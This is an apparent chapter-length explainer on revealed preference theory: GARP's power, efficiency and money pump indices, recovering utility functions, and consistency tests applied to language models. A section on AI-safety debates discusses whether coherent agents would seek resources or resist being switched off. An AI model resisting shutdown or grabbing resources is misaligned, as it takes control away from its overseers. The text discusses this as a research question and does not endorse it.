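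In 1991 Reinhard Selten proposed measuring how permissive a theory is by its area, the share of all possible outcomes that it allows. For GARP, the outcomes are the possible ways to spend the budgets, and the area is the share of them that satisfy the axiom. If a random shopper is equally likely to choose any division of her money among the goods, the test's power is one minus the area.

The shopper who failed the test had 10 to spend at prices (2, 1) on her first trip and 10 at prices (1, 2) on her second. A shopper with these budgets could have afforded her first bundle on the second trip only if she spent at least two-thirds of her first budget on the first good, which was the more expensive one that day. She could have afforded her second bundle on the first trip only if she spent at least two-thirds of her second budget on the second good. A random shopper meets each condition with probability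 1/3 and violates GARP only if she meets both, which has probability 1/9. The area is therefore 8/9, so a pass on these budgets is weak evidence of anything.

More trips raise the power, but it is hard to say how many are enough. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a shopper who passes on ten trips to a student who passes a ten-question exam by guessing. They assume that the economist draws budgets at random and that purchases don't jump when prices change slightly, and calculate a number of observations sufficient to detect, with a chosen probability, any shopper whose behaviour is at least a given distance from utility maximization. This number rises steeply with the number of goods, which appears as an exponent in their formula. To use the formula, an economist would also need to know how sharply purchases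 can respond to prices, which is usually unknown.

Uniformly random choice is also a weak benchmark, since few real people shop that way. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, instead draw the simulated choices from those that real subjects made on the same budgets. They also propose an index for records that pass, based on how far the budgets would have to shift before a violation appeared. If a small shift is enough, the test was sensitive. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, take random behaviour, rather than utility maximization, as the null hypothesis. They conclude that a consumer approximately maximizes utility only if the data provide evidence against random behaviour.

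### Why more goods make the test weaker

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that for a fixed number of shopping trips, the share of possible behaviour that GARP rules out falls to zero exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, even though one might expect a shopper to contradict herself more often when weighing up twenty goods instead of two.

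Adding goods to the two budgets above shows why. Suppose half the goods cost 2 and half cost 1 on the first trip, and the prices are swapped on the second. A violation still requires the shopper to spend at least two-thirds of her money on each trip on the goods that cost 2 that day.

| Number of goods | Probability that random spending violates GARP | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 0.889 |
| 4 | 6.7% | 0.933 |
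| 10 | 2.1% | 0.979 |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.996 |

With twenty goods, most ways of dividing the budget spread the money fairly evenly, so few of them put two-thirds of it on the more expensive half. Crawford and Tian compare this to a long series of coin tosses, where results near half heads are common because many more sequences produce them.

The general theorem needs two assumptions about prices. The ratio of a good's price on one trip to its price on another, with each price divided by that trip's budget, must stay within fixed bounds. And the differences between goods in these ratios must not fade away as the number of goods grows. If A is the area, K the number of goods and C the number of possible cycles among the trips, then

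A ≥ 1 − C·exp(−cK)

for some positive constant c that doesn't depend on K.

The proof starts from the fact that for any one good, the price ratios around a cycle multiply to 1. If we average the ratios at each link over all goods, the averages therefore multiply to at least 1, and to more than 1 if the goods' prices moved differently. In that case, at least one link has an average ratio above 1. (In the example, both links average (2 + ½)/2 = 1.25.) At such a link, goods were on average more expensive on the trip when the shopper supposedly could have afforded the other bundle. She could have afforded it only if it consisted mainly of goods that were cheaper on that trip, and such lopsided bundles become exponentially rare as goods are added.

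The theorem describes a limit, so adding a single good does not necessarily weaken the test. If we add a third good to the two-good example and keep its price the same on both trips, the area stays at 8/9.

To measure how quickly the test weakens as the number of goods grows, Crawford and Tian simulated random shoppers facing prices that varied as much as those in a real data set, which covers nearly a million grocery transactions by 2,100 households in Denver between 1993 and 1995. With 10 trips, the area, which is the share of random shoppers who pass, rises above 0.9 at 9 goods. With 20 trips it rises above 0.9 at 13 goods, and even with 50 trips it reaches 0.95 at 20 goods. With 10 trips and 24 goods, far fewer goods than a supermarket stocks, the area is 0.9996, so only about four random shoppers in ten thousand would fail.

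An economist can recover some of the lost power by assuming more. Under weak separability, the goods fall into groups, and a shopper's ranking of bundles within one group doesn't depend on what she buys from the others. Additive separability goes further and makes her total utility a sum of one utility for each group. Both assumptions reduce the area for 10 trips and 24 goods:

| Assumption | Three groups of eight | Six groups of four |
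|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |
| Weak separability | at most 0.73 | at most 0.07 |
| Additive separability | 0.66 | 0.005 |

The figures for weak separability are upper bounds because nobody knows a fast exact test for it, and Crawford and Tian checked only that the purchases satisfied GARP overall and within each group. With six groups of four, a pass would be impressive, but a failure would be ambiguous because the shopper might have consistent preferences that aren't separable into those groups.

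Experimenters can also choose budgets that cross often. A well-known laboratory design with 25 budgets has an area of 0.60 when extended to 20 goods, compared with 0.99 for budgets that vary like the Denver prices. With few goods and many budgets, people do fail the test. When Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, applied it to 154 subjects who each chose from 50 budgets over three goods, only 20 satisfied GARP.

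### How large is a violation?

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a shopper who contradicts herself once over a few pence gets the same result as one who does so on every trip. Economists therefore also measure the size of the failure, most often with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index.

The index depends on a number e between 0 and 1 that shrinks every budget in the comparisons. Bundle xₜ counts as revealed preferred to xₛ only if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e pₜ·xₜ, and as strictly preferred only if the inequality is strict. Shrinking the budgets removes comparisons, which breaks cycles. The index is the highest e at which no forbidden cycle remains or, if there is no highest value, the least upper bound of such values.

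The shopper who failed spent 10 on each trip when the other bundle would have cost 8. At e = 0.9, her reduced budget is 9, which still exceeds 8, so the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8, her reduced budget is 8, so each bundle is at least as good as the other and neither is strictly better, which is consistent with GARP. Any higher e makes both preferences strict again, so her index is 0.8.

The money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced in 2011, measures how much a trader could earn from the shopper's inconsistency. He could buy (4, 2) for 8 at the second trip's prices and sell it to her for the 10 she paid on the first trip. He could also buy (2, 4) for 8 at the first trip's prices and sell it to her for the 10 she paid on the second. He would earn 4 and she would spend 20, so the index is 4/20 = 0.2. For a cycle of any length, the index is the sum of the differences between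 what she paid on each trip and what the next bundle in the cycle would have cost at the same prices, divided by her total spending.

A record can contain many cycles, and Echenique and colleagues proposed taking the mean or median money pump index over all of them. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example with three trips and three cycles, whose indices are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2, for a mean of about 0.19. Listing every cycle quickly becomes impractical as the number of trips grows, because 25 trips have more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten. Computing the exact mean is NP-hard, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. Kader instead estimates the mean from random samples of cycles, weighting each cycle to correct for how often it turns up. For 396 households that violated GARP, this took seconds and gave results close to those from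 cycles of at most four trips.

Many applied papers interpret an efficiency index of 0.8 as a consumer wasting 20 percent of her income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste only makes sense relative to some goal she could have reached for less money, and no utility function explains her choices. He gives a record of two purchases, each costing 1, whose efficiency index is 0.8. If the consumer had bought each bundle at the other's prices, she would have spent 1.3 instead of 2, a saving of 35 percent, so the money pump index is 0.35. The shopper in our example has the same efficiency index but a money pump index of 0.2. The money pump index counts the savings on every purchase in the cycle, while the efficiency index depends only on the smallest.

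Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index with a more careful interpretation. An index of 0.8 means that under some utility function, the shopper could not have saved materially more than 20 percent on any trip while reaching the same utility, and that under every well-behaved utility function, she could have saved about that much on at least one trip. For our shopper, the function U(a, b) = min(2a + b, a + 2b) gives both bundles a utility of 8, and on each trip the cheapest way to reach 8 costs 8. No other function makes the possible saving smaller than 20 percent on both trips, because whichever bundle it ranks at least as high as the other was available for 8 when she paid 10 for the other. Echenique accepts this interpretation and recommends that applied papers adopt it.

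His other objections concern comparisons between people. Suppose Alice and Bob each have two sets of preferences. Alice follows the same set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. On the budgets in Echenique's example, both have an index of 0.8, although Alice's behaviour is much more stable. The index also depends on the choice of budgets. In another of his examples, a consumer who switches between two sets of preferences scores about 0.2 on one pair of budgets and passes GARP on another. The pairs differ only in which goods carry which prices, so a random shopper would fail GARP equally often on both, and Bronars's measure would be the same for both.

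The index can even equal 1 when GARP fails. Suppose a shopper buys (3, 2) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 3) at prices (1, 2). On the first trip both bundles cost 5, and on the second she pays 8 when (3, 2) would have cost 7. These choices violate GARP, but at any e below 1 the first choice no longer reveals a preference for (3, 2) over (2, 3), so the cycle disappears. The money pump index is positive, at 1/13.

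There is no agreed threshold for an acceptable score either. Hal Varian suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", borrowing the number from significance tests.

### Tests on language models

Researchers can give a language model a budget and a list of prices, ask it to choose quantities, and apply the same tests. In 2023 Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing money. According to *Revealed Rationality*, the mean efficiency index was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than for people in comparable experiments. Each task had only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets.

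*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests on four families of models and compares them with earlier experiments on people:

| Task | GPT | DeepSeek | Llama | Qwen | Averages in human experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.980 | 0.881 to 0.980 |
| Sharing money | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.994 | 0.860 to 0.967 |

The researchers also simulated 100 agents that chose at random over 25 decisions. These agents scored significantly lower than all four models, so the test had power against random choice.

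But random choice is an even less plausible alternative for a language model than for a shopper. A spreadsheet formula that spends half of every budget on each of two goods would score 1.000 on any number of budgets, because someone with the utility function U(a, b) = a × b would spend the same way. A near-perfect score therefore can't show whether a model weighs the options or applies a fixed rule.

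Changing how the options are presented is a more demanding test. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. All of them avoided options with a lower return and higher risk. They also ranked investments almost without cycles. Eleven scored at least 0.957 out of 1 for transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

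The same models did badly when the researchers changed something that should not matter. When offered two identical investments, most models strongly favoured one position, and nine of the twelve scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means no favouritism. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two over the other. Scores for resisting this effect ranged from 0.122 to 0.920.

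Buchanan and Foster showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel the effect of position before they looked for cycles. The transitivity scores, which show almost no cycles, therefore apply to the averaged preferences, and the individual answers could be less consistent.

### Checking consistency without an answer key

In *Revealed Rationality* (August 2026), MIT economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using such axioms to evaluate and train language models. A consistency check needs only the model's own answers, whereas most evaluations need an answer key or human ratings. The evaluator generates choice problems, records the model's choices and calculates a penalty, such as one minus the efficiency index. Because GARP is necessary and sufficient for utility maximization, a model that satisfies it can't fail any other test of utility maximization on the same data.

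The method also works for beliefs. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 50 percent chance that it will not. Someone could charge the model 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. The model would pay 1.10 in total and get back 1 whether or not it rains. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti shows that stated probabilities avoid such guaranteed losses exactly when they fit some coherent assignment of probabilities. The guaranteed loss can serve as the penalty, and it can be calculated before anyone knows whether it will rain.

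The efficiency index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, and Andrews deals with this by choosing the prices at random. If the model's choices use up each budget and depend only on that budget and its prices, exact ties then have probability zero, so the index equals 1 only when GARP holds. Aguiar and Kashaev raise other doubts. The penalty might interfere with training in unexpected ways, someone has to choose its weight, and there is evidence that the index is sensitive to the design of the test. They prefer to use GARP to generate training data. When they trained a forecasting model on artificial shoppers who satisfied GARP, its error in predicting real people's next purchase fell by 31 percent, even though most of those people violated GARP.

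Andrews states the proposal's main limit himself, which is that a model can satisfy every axiom while its beliefs and objective are both terrible. A model that consistently buys as much poison as it can afford would pass GARP. The penalties encourage consistency with some objective, but developers need other evidence to tell which one. Researchers also disagree about how coherent current models are. *Revealed Rationality* cites work from 2025 in which larger models had increasingly coherent values, some of them unappealing, and a 2026 follow-up that found substantial incoherence.

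### Describing the options more finely

All these tests assume that we know when two options are the same. Amartya Sen showed why this assumption matters in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit bowl and politely takes nothing. If there had been two, he would have taken one. So he chooses nothing over an apple when those are the only options, but chooses the apple when a second one is available. In another example, an acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she accepts. If he had offered her a choice between tea and cocaine, she would have gone home, because she would have learned something about him from the offer.

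Both people violate the usual consistency conditions, but neither is confused. Their choices become consistent if we describe the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" is a different act from "taking an apple and leaving one", and the guest dislikes only the first. Sen concluded that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without looking beyond them to what the person is trying to do.

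But the same redescription can make any choices pass the test. Suppose we describe every option as a pair (x, B), where x is an item and B is the menu it appears on. No pair appears on two menus, so no cycle can link one menu to another. A utility function that gives 1 to each chosen pair and 0 to every other pair rationalizes the whole record. For purchases, putting a date on every good has the same effect. If bread on Monday and bread on Tuesday are different goods, no bundle from one trip was available on another, and every possible record satisfies GARP.

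In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Politeness is a reason to distinguish taking the last apple from taking an apple when another is left, but a difference in the menu alone is not. This restriction gives the axioms some content again, but someone must first decide which preferences are rational, a judgement that revealed preference theory was meant to avoid.

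Tests on language models also require a decision about which situations to treat as the same. Andrews treats two wordings of a problem as the same problem, so he penalises a model for answering them differently. But he recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, and testing its consistency only within that role, because it isn't clear that a model playing two characters should agree with itself. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, a model that favours whichever investment is listed first has contradictory preferences over investments, but it would look consistent if we counted "this investment, listed first" as a separate option. That description seems wrong because nobody who asks for investment advice cares about the order of the list, but we can only know this if we already know something about the intended objective.

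### Do coherent choices imply a goal?

Researchers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites for discussing AI safety, have debated a related question for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others argued that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can be led through a cycle of choices that loses resources at each step. On this view, a highly capable AI should look like an agent that maximizes expected utility. Many worries about such systems assume that they will pursue some goal relentlessly.

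In 2018 Rohin Shah replied with a post called *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. He argued that if utility can depend on the entire history of the world, including the agent's own actions, then any behaviour maximizes some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to histories in which the agent does what it actually does, and 0 to all others. Even a robot that only twitches forever maximizes expected utility in this sense. So the coherence theorems alone cannot show that a capable AI will seek resources or resist being switched off. That conclusion needs a further assumption about what the AI's utility depends on.

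One kind of reply restricts the utility functions that count. Vanessa Kosoy proposed scoring an explanation by how well the agent's behaviour serves a utility function, with a deduction if the function is complicated. This rules out functions that merely list everything the agent did, but not "the number of twitches", which is simple enough to avoid the deduction. John Wentworth would let value depend only on the states the agent reaches, with nothing gained or lost along the way. No such function can explain an agent that keeps paying to return to where it started. But the restriction also excludes agents that care about how they act, such as one that wants to keep its promises.

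Katja Grace gave a different reply in 2021, arguing that coherence arguments describe a pressure on agents, whatever utility function an observer might fit to them. An agent that wants several things, and notices that its choices work against each other, has a reason to change them. Over time this should make it pursue its goals more effectively. The argument applies to an agent that already wants something and can modify itself, but the twitching robot has no such reason to change.

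Elliott Thornley challenged the older argument about exploitation in 2023. Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo, and still has none when the Rome holiday includes a free breakfast. It might swap Rome with breakfast for Oslo, then Oslo for Rome without breakfast, and end up worse off. Thornley pointed out that the agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. It then loses nothing, but its preferences remain incomplete, so no single utility function represents them.

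## How much of the utility function do consistent choices fix?

Once a shopper passes a demanding test, an economist may accept that she maximizes some utility function. He will then want to know which one, or at least how she would choose between bundles she has not yet faced. Economists call this the problem of recoverability.

The shopper who passed GARP bought (3, 4) at prices (2, 1) on trip 1 and (4, 1) at prices (1, 2) on trip 2. If both multipliers equal 1, the Afriat inequalities require the utility of (3, 4) to exceed that of (4, 1) by at least 1 and at most 5. Every gap in that range gives a utility function that explains both purchases. If (4, 1) has a utility of 9, the two extremes are:

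| Utility function | (3, 4) | (4, 1) | (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 1: min(2a + b, a + 2b + 3) | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Gap of 5: min(2a + b + 4, a + 2b + 3) | 14 | 9 | 10 |

The last column is for (3, 2), a bundle she has never bought. Any increasing utility function ranks (3, 2) below (3, 4), which has more of the second good and as much of the first. But the two functions rank (3, 2) and (4, 1) differently. Her purchases don't show which of these she prefers, because on trip 2 she had only 6 to spend and (3, 2) would have cost 7.

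The size of the gap is not meaningful in itself, because relabelling the utilities could stretch or shrink it. But no relabelling turns one of these functions into the other, because they rank the bundles differently. An economist could tell them apart by offering her a choice between (3, 2) and (4, 1).

### Bounds on a new bundle

Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to infer from a set of purchases how a new bundle ranks against others, without assuming a formula for utility. The test uses all the price lists at which the shopper could buy the new bundle without violating GARP. If buying it at every one of those price lists would reveal a strict preference for it over another bundle y, directly or through a chain of choices, then y is revealed worse than the new bundle. Swapping the two bundles' roles in the test identifies those revealed better.

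For example, (0, 3) is revealed worse than (3, 2), although it has more of the second good. Whatever the prices, buying (3, 2) would show that she prefers it to (0, 3). If the second good costs at most three times as much as the first, anyone who can afford (3, 2) can also afford (0, 3). If it costs more than that, she can also afford (4, 1), which swaps a unit of the expensive good for a unit of the cheap one. Buying (3, 2) would then show that she prefers it to (4, 1), which she chose on trip 2 when (0, 3) would also have cost 6.

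The same reasoning applies to every bundle she could have afforded on trip 2 that has at most three units of the first good. The assumption that more is better places bundles with more of one good and no less of the other above (3, 2), and her purchases reveal no other bundles to be better. The indifference curve through (3, 2) can run anywhere between these two regions, and (4, 1) lies between them.

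These bounds assume that she would buy (3, 2) at some prices. If her indifference curve had a dent there, she might never buy it, and could even prefer (0, 3) to it. Convex preferences rule out such a dent. The assumption of convexity can therefore change what an economist concludes from a finite set of purchases from straight budgets, even though those purchases cannot refute it.

Varian's approach also gives forecasts of demand. Suppose the shopper next has 5 to spend at prices (1, 1). She can afford (4, 1), so she shouldn't buy more than four units of the first good. Buying (5, 0), for instance, would contradict trip 2, when she chose (4, 1) although (5, 0) was cheaper. Any purchase with between zero and four units of the first good would be consistent with GARP, so the forecast is a range that includes both (3, 2) and (4, 1).

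### What more data can settle

More purchases narrow the range. Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 1978 that, under certain conditions, the preferences an economist fits to a shopper's purchases converge to the shopper's true preferences as the number of purchases grows. *Exact inference from finite market data* (Malhotra, Kübler and Polemarchakis, 2021) uses Mas-Colell's earlier work to show that if the shopper strictly prefers bundle x to bundle y, and the observed prices eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible price list, then some finite number of purchases will reveal that preference. But however many purchases the economist has seen, he still can't rank some other pairs of bundles.

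Their theorem requires preferences to be continuous, increasing and strictly convex. It also requires a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the distance between neighbouring indifference curves can vary from place to place. No finite set of purchases can test the Lipschitz condition or strict convexity. Yet Malhotra and colleagues find that the theorem fails without the Lipschitz condition.

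In a simpler setting, an experimenter offers Bob pairs of bundles and infers his preferences from his choices, relying mainly on continuity and monotonicity. Suppose he prefers x to y. By continuity, he also prefers a slightly smaller version of x to a slightly larger version of y. If the experimenter keeps offering pairs from all over the range, she will eventually offer him such a pair, and he will choose the smaller version of x. By monotonicity, more is better, so x is better than the bundle he chose and y is worse than the one he rejected. She can then conclude that he prefers x to y without ever having offered him that choice.

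Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, show what can go wrong without monotonicity. Suppose Bob prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, and the experimenter asks about every number except 0. She could fit a utility function that equals 1 at zero, drops to 0 just to the right of it, then climbs back to 1. If the drop is close enough to zero, the function fits all the choices she has collected. As she collects more, she can move the drop closer to zero. In the limit, her estimate ranks 0 equal to every other number, even though Bob thinks 0 is the worst.

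Their general theorem excludes such cases with two requirements. The first is local strictness, which means that if x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y for which the preference is strict. The second is that the set of preferences under consideration must be closed, meaning it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its members. Every preference in the example is locally strict, but their limit is not. If the experimenter also asks about a wide enough range of pairs, any preferences from the set that fit the choices converge to a single preference. The theorem has a version for people who make mistakes. As long as Bob is always more likely to choose the better option, and exact ties almost never come up, the preference that contradicts the fewest of his choices also converges to the true one.

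For purchases that violate GARP, there may be no best-fitting utility function. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, describe a shopper who spends 12 on (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and 12 on (2, 5) at prices (1, 2). She violates GARP because each bundle was affordable when she bought the other, and (2, 5) was strictly cheaper than (4, 4) when she bought (4, 4). But if she had bought (3.99, 4.02) instead of (4, 4), she would have passed. Utility functions can therefore come arbitrarily close to explaining her purchases, but none comes closest. Chen and colleagues suggest relying only on comparisons on which all sufficiently well-fitting utility functions agree.

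### How many choices are enough?

Convergence describes what happens as the number of observations grows without limit, but an economist with five hundred observations may want to know how good his predictions are now. Computer scientists address this with probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A class of preferences is PAC learnable if some method, given a large enough sample, gives an error rate below any chosen ε with any chosen level of confidence. The method and sample size must work whichever preference in the class is the true one and however the choice problems are distributed. But the guarantee applies only to new problems from the same distribution, so it wouldn't cover Danish car buyers after a large tax cut.

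Whether a class of preferences is learnable depends on how flexible it is. Suppose we think Alice maximizes her expected winnings but don't know how likely she thinks rain is. We offer her a choice between 30 pence for certain and a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Either choice fits some belief about rain. We then offer her a choice between 60 pence and the same ticket. If she took the 30 pence over the ticket but now prefers the ticket to 60 pence, no belief explains both choices.

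The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a theory is the size of the largest set of questions for which the theory could explain every possible combination of answers. A theory with a small VC dimension is easy to refute. It is also easy to learn, because it is less able to fit chance patterns in the data. Under a technical condition, a theory of choices between two options is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

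*On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) studies three theories of choice under uncertainty, assuming people care only about average payoffs. For expected utility, the dimension grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the world. With 10 states, 11 choices are enough to make refutation possible. Choquet expected utility, which lets beliefs break the usual rule for adding probabilities, needs more than 250 choices for 10 states and more than 180,000 for 20. Max–min expected utility assumes people have a set of possible probabilities and judge each option by the worst of them. With three or more states, its dimension is infinite, so it isn't learnable unless we restrict the set of probabilities.

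The class of all complete and transitive preferences is also too flexible, because some such preference fits any set of answers if no option appears in more than one question. For purchases, Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra showed in 2006 that no method can learn the class of all increasing utility functions. Narrower classes are much easier to learn. *Learning economic parameters from revealed preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) studies utility functions that are weighted sums of the quantities of d goods. Learning one to an error rate of ε takes about d/ε purchases, ignoring logarithmic factors, so ten goods and an error rate of 1 percent would take on the order of a thousand purchases.

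### Restricting the shape of utility

Economists often assume that preferences are homothetic, which means that if a shopper prefers one bundle to another, she also prefers double the first to double the second. *Non-parametric Tests of Consumer Behaviour* (Varian, 1983) gives a test for this, which requires the product of the ratios (pₜ·xₛ)/(pₜ·xₜ) around every cycle of trips to be at least 1.

A shopper can pass GARP and fail this test. Suppose she spends 9 on (1, 4) at prices (1, 2) and 2 on (1, 0) at prices (2, 1). She couldn't have afforded (1, 4) on the second trip, so there is no cycle. If her preferences were homothetic, then with 8 to spend at the second trip's prices she would be content to buy (4, 0), even though (1, 4) would cost only 6. But on the first trip she bought (1, 4) when (4, 0) would have cost only 4. The product of the ratios is 1/9 × 6/2 = 1/3.

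Our original shopper passes, since 9/10 × 11/6 = 1.65, which is above 1. If we assume her preferences are homothetic, we can also bound how much she values (3, 4) relative to (4, 1). On trip 1 she bought (3, 4) when she could have afforded 10/9 of (4, 1), so (3, 4) is at least as good as that multiple. If we scale trip 2 up to a budget of 11, she would buy 11/6 of (4, 1) when she could have had (3, 4), so (3, 4) is at most as good as that multiple. She therefore values (3, 4) the same as some multiple of (4, 1) between 1.11 and 1.83. This range doesn't settle whether she prefers (3, 2) or (4, 1).

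A shopper's preferences are weakly separable in food if her ranking of food bundles doesn't depend on her other purchases. Varian's test for this has two stages. First, the food purchases alone must satisfy the Afriat inequalities for some utility V and multiplier μ for each trip's food. Second, we treat food as a single good with quantity V and price 1/μ, and check whether it satisfies GARP together with everything else. Many values of V and μ can pass the first stage, and we have to find some that also pass the second. *Testing for separability is hard* (Echenique, 2014) proves that this problem is NP-complete, which helps explain why nobody knows a fast exact test. *A test for weakly separable preferences* (Quah, 2014) gives necessary and sufficient conditions that generalize Afriat's theorem.

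Additive separability is a stronger assumption but easier to test, because its conditions are all linear. Each group must satisfy its own Afriat inequalities, and every group must have the same multiplier λₜ on a given trip. Suppose our shopper's utility is f(a) + g(b), with both functions concave and both multipliers again equal to 1. Her purchases then imply that a fourth unit of the first good and a second unit of the second good each add between 1 and 2 to her utility. Her choice between (3, 2) and (4, 1) depends on which of these two units adds more, so we still can't predict it.

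### Risk, beliefs and time

Now suppose the two goods are sums of money, one paid if a coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails. An expected-utility maximizer values a bundle at ½u(a) + ½u(b), and she is risk-averse if u is concave. Our shopper's purchases fit the risk-averse model, since each time she bought more of the cheaper payoff. Under this model, (3, 2) is at least as good as (4, 1), because the two bundles have the same average payoff but (4, 1) is riskier. This ranking follows from the model's assumptions without any data on her purchases.

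If we don't know how likely she thinks each outcome is, we have to infer her beliefs as well as her utility function. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, explains that a risk-averse person who buys more money for one state than for another must think that state more likely or face a lower price for money in it. On trip 1 our shopper bought more for tails when money for heads cost twice as much, so the probability she gives to heads can't exceed 2/3. On trip 2 she did the reverse, so it can't be below 1/3. If that probability is 1/2, (3, 2) is at least as good as (4, 1), but if it is 2/3, (4, 1) can be better, for example if extra money is worth the same to her at every level above 1 and at least four times as much below 1.

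Other purchases can satisfy GARP without fitting any belief about the probability of heads. Suppose someone buys (2, 1) at prices (2, 1) and (5, 6) at prices (1, 2). GARP holds because the buyer could not afford the second bundle on the first trip. Each time, the buyer chose more money in the state where it cost twice as much, so the first purchase requires a probability of heads of at least 2/3 and the second requires one of at most 1/3.

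Echenique and Kota Saito turned this idea into an exact test in 2015. *Revealed Rationality* states their condition in full. It applies to any list of payoff pairs that has the larger payoff first in each pair and in which every trip and every state appears equally often in first and second place. For each such list, the product of the price ratios, first over second, must be at most 1. In the example, the pairs are 2 and 1 from the first trip and 6 and 5 from the second. Their price ratios multiply to 2 × 2 = 4, so the choices fail the test.

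To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that u is smooth and every payoff is positive. An optimal purchase satisfies

μ(s) u′(xₜ(s)) = λₜ pₜ(s)

where μ(s) is the probability of state s, xₜ(s) is the payoff she bought for it on trip t, and pₜ(s) is its price. When we multiply the price ratios, the unknown multipliers cancel because the trips balance, and the unknown probabilities cancel because the states balance. Only ratios of marginal utilities remain. None is above 1, because a larger payoff has a lower or equal marginal utility. Echenique and Saito proved that the condition is also sufficient for a concave utility function and a set of positive probabilities to explain the purchases. If we know the probabilities, we can divide each price by the probability of its state, and then only the trips have to balance.

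People often fail this test. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) found that most of their subjects' choices were consistent with some utility function. The subjects also responded to prices in the direction subjective expected utility predicts, but too weakly to satisfy the theory. The results were similar for students and for a general sample of Americans, and max–min expected utility explained nothing more. Andrews proposes the same test for language models, because a model could have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences and still fail to combine them in its decisions.

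The mathematics is similar if the two goods are money now and money next year. Under exponential discounting, the shopper values a bundle at u(a) + δu(b), where δ is her discount factor, and money n years away has weight δⁿ. If u is concave, her first purchase requires δ to be at least 1/2, because she bought less for now than for later when money now cost twice as much. Her second purchase allows any δ up to 2. With only two dates, δ could be any weight on the later date, so we need at least three dates to test whether the weights follow the exponential pattern 1, δ, δ².

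### Why gambles fix a scale

Even unlimited purchase data reveal only how a shopper ranks bundles of goods, so if a utility function U explains the purchases, U³ or any other strictly increasing transformation of U does too. Choices among gambles restrict the utility function much more tightly if the person maximizes expected utility. If the expected value of u explains those choices, the only other functions whose expected values also explain them are αu + β, where α is positive.

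Gambles remove the rest of the freedom because a probability can serve as a ruler. Return to the person who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water. Offer a choice between coffee and a gamble that gives tea with probability q and water otherwise. When q is close to 1 the person takes the gamble, and when it is close to 0 they take the coffee. At some value in between they are indifferent, and there

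u(coffee) = q u(tea) + (1 − q) u(water)

Suppose a person is indifferent between coffee and a gamble that gives tea with probability q and water otherwise. If we set u(tea) to 1 and u(water) to 0, then u(coffee) = q. Using other numbers for tea and water only changes the unit and the zero point. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and water imply q = 1/2, while 100, 2 and 1 imply q = 1/99. A single choice between coffee and a gamble with a 1/4 chance of tea can therefore distinguish these two sets of utilities. If the person makes no mistakes, each choice can halve the range of possible values for q, so ten choices locate it to within about 0.001.

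Mistaken choices make the utility function harder to recover. Chambers and colleagues give a sample size sufficient to estimate an expected utility function from randomly chosen pairs of gambles. With three prizes and a probability of a mistaken choice that stays safely below one half, this sample size grows with the sixteenth power of the desired precision, so halving the estimation error multiplies it by about 65,000. This is an upper bound, and a real experiment may need far fewer choices. Because expected utility is linear in probabilities, the experimenter can learn the whole function from gambles in one small region, provided the probabilities of all the prizes can vary there.

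Additive separability also fixes a scale, without any gambles. If utility is f(a) + g(b), we can measure an increase in the first good by how much of the second the shopper would give up for it. What remains free in each class, even with unlimited choices of the relevant kind, is as follows:

| Class | Form of utility | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| General | Any increasing U | Any increasing transformation |
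| Homothetic | Doubling a bundle doubles U | The unit |
| Weakly separable | U depends on food only through V(food) | Any increasing transformation of U, and of V if U is adjusted to match |
| Additively separable | f(a) + g(b) | One common unit, and a separate constant for each function |
| Expected utility | Average of u with known probabilities | The unit and zero point of u |
| Subjective expected utility | Average of u with unknown probabilities | The unit and zero point of u |
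| Exponential discounting | Sum of δⁿu | The unit and zero point of u |

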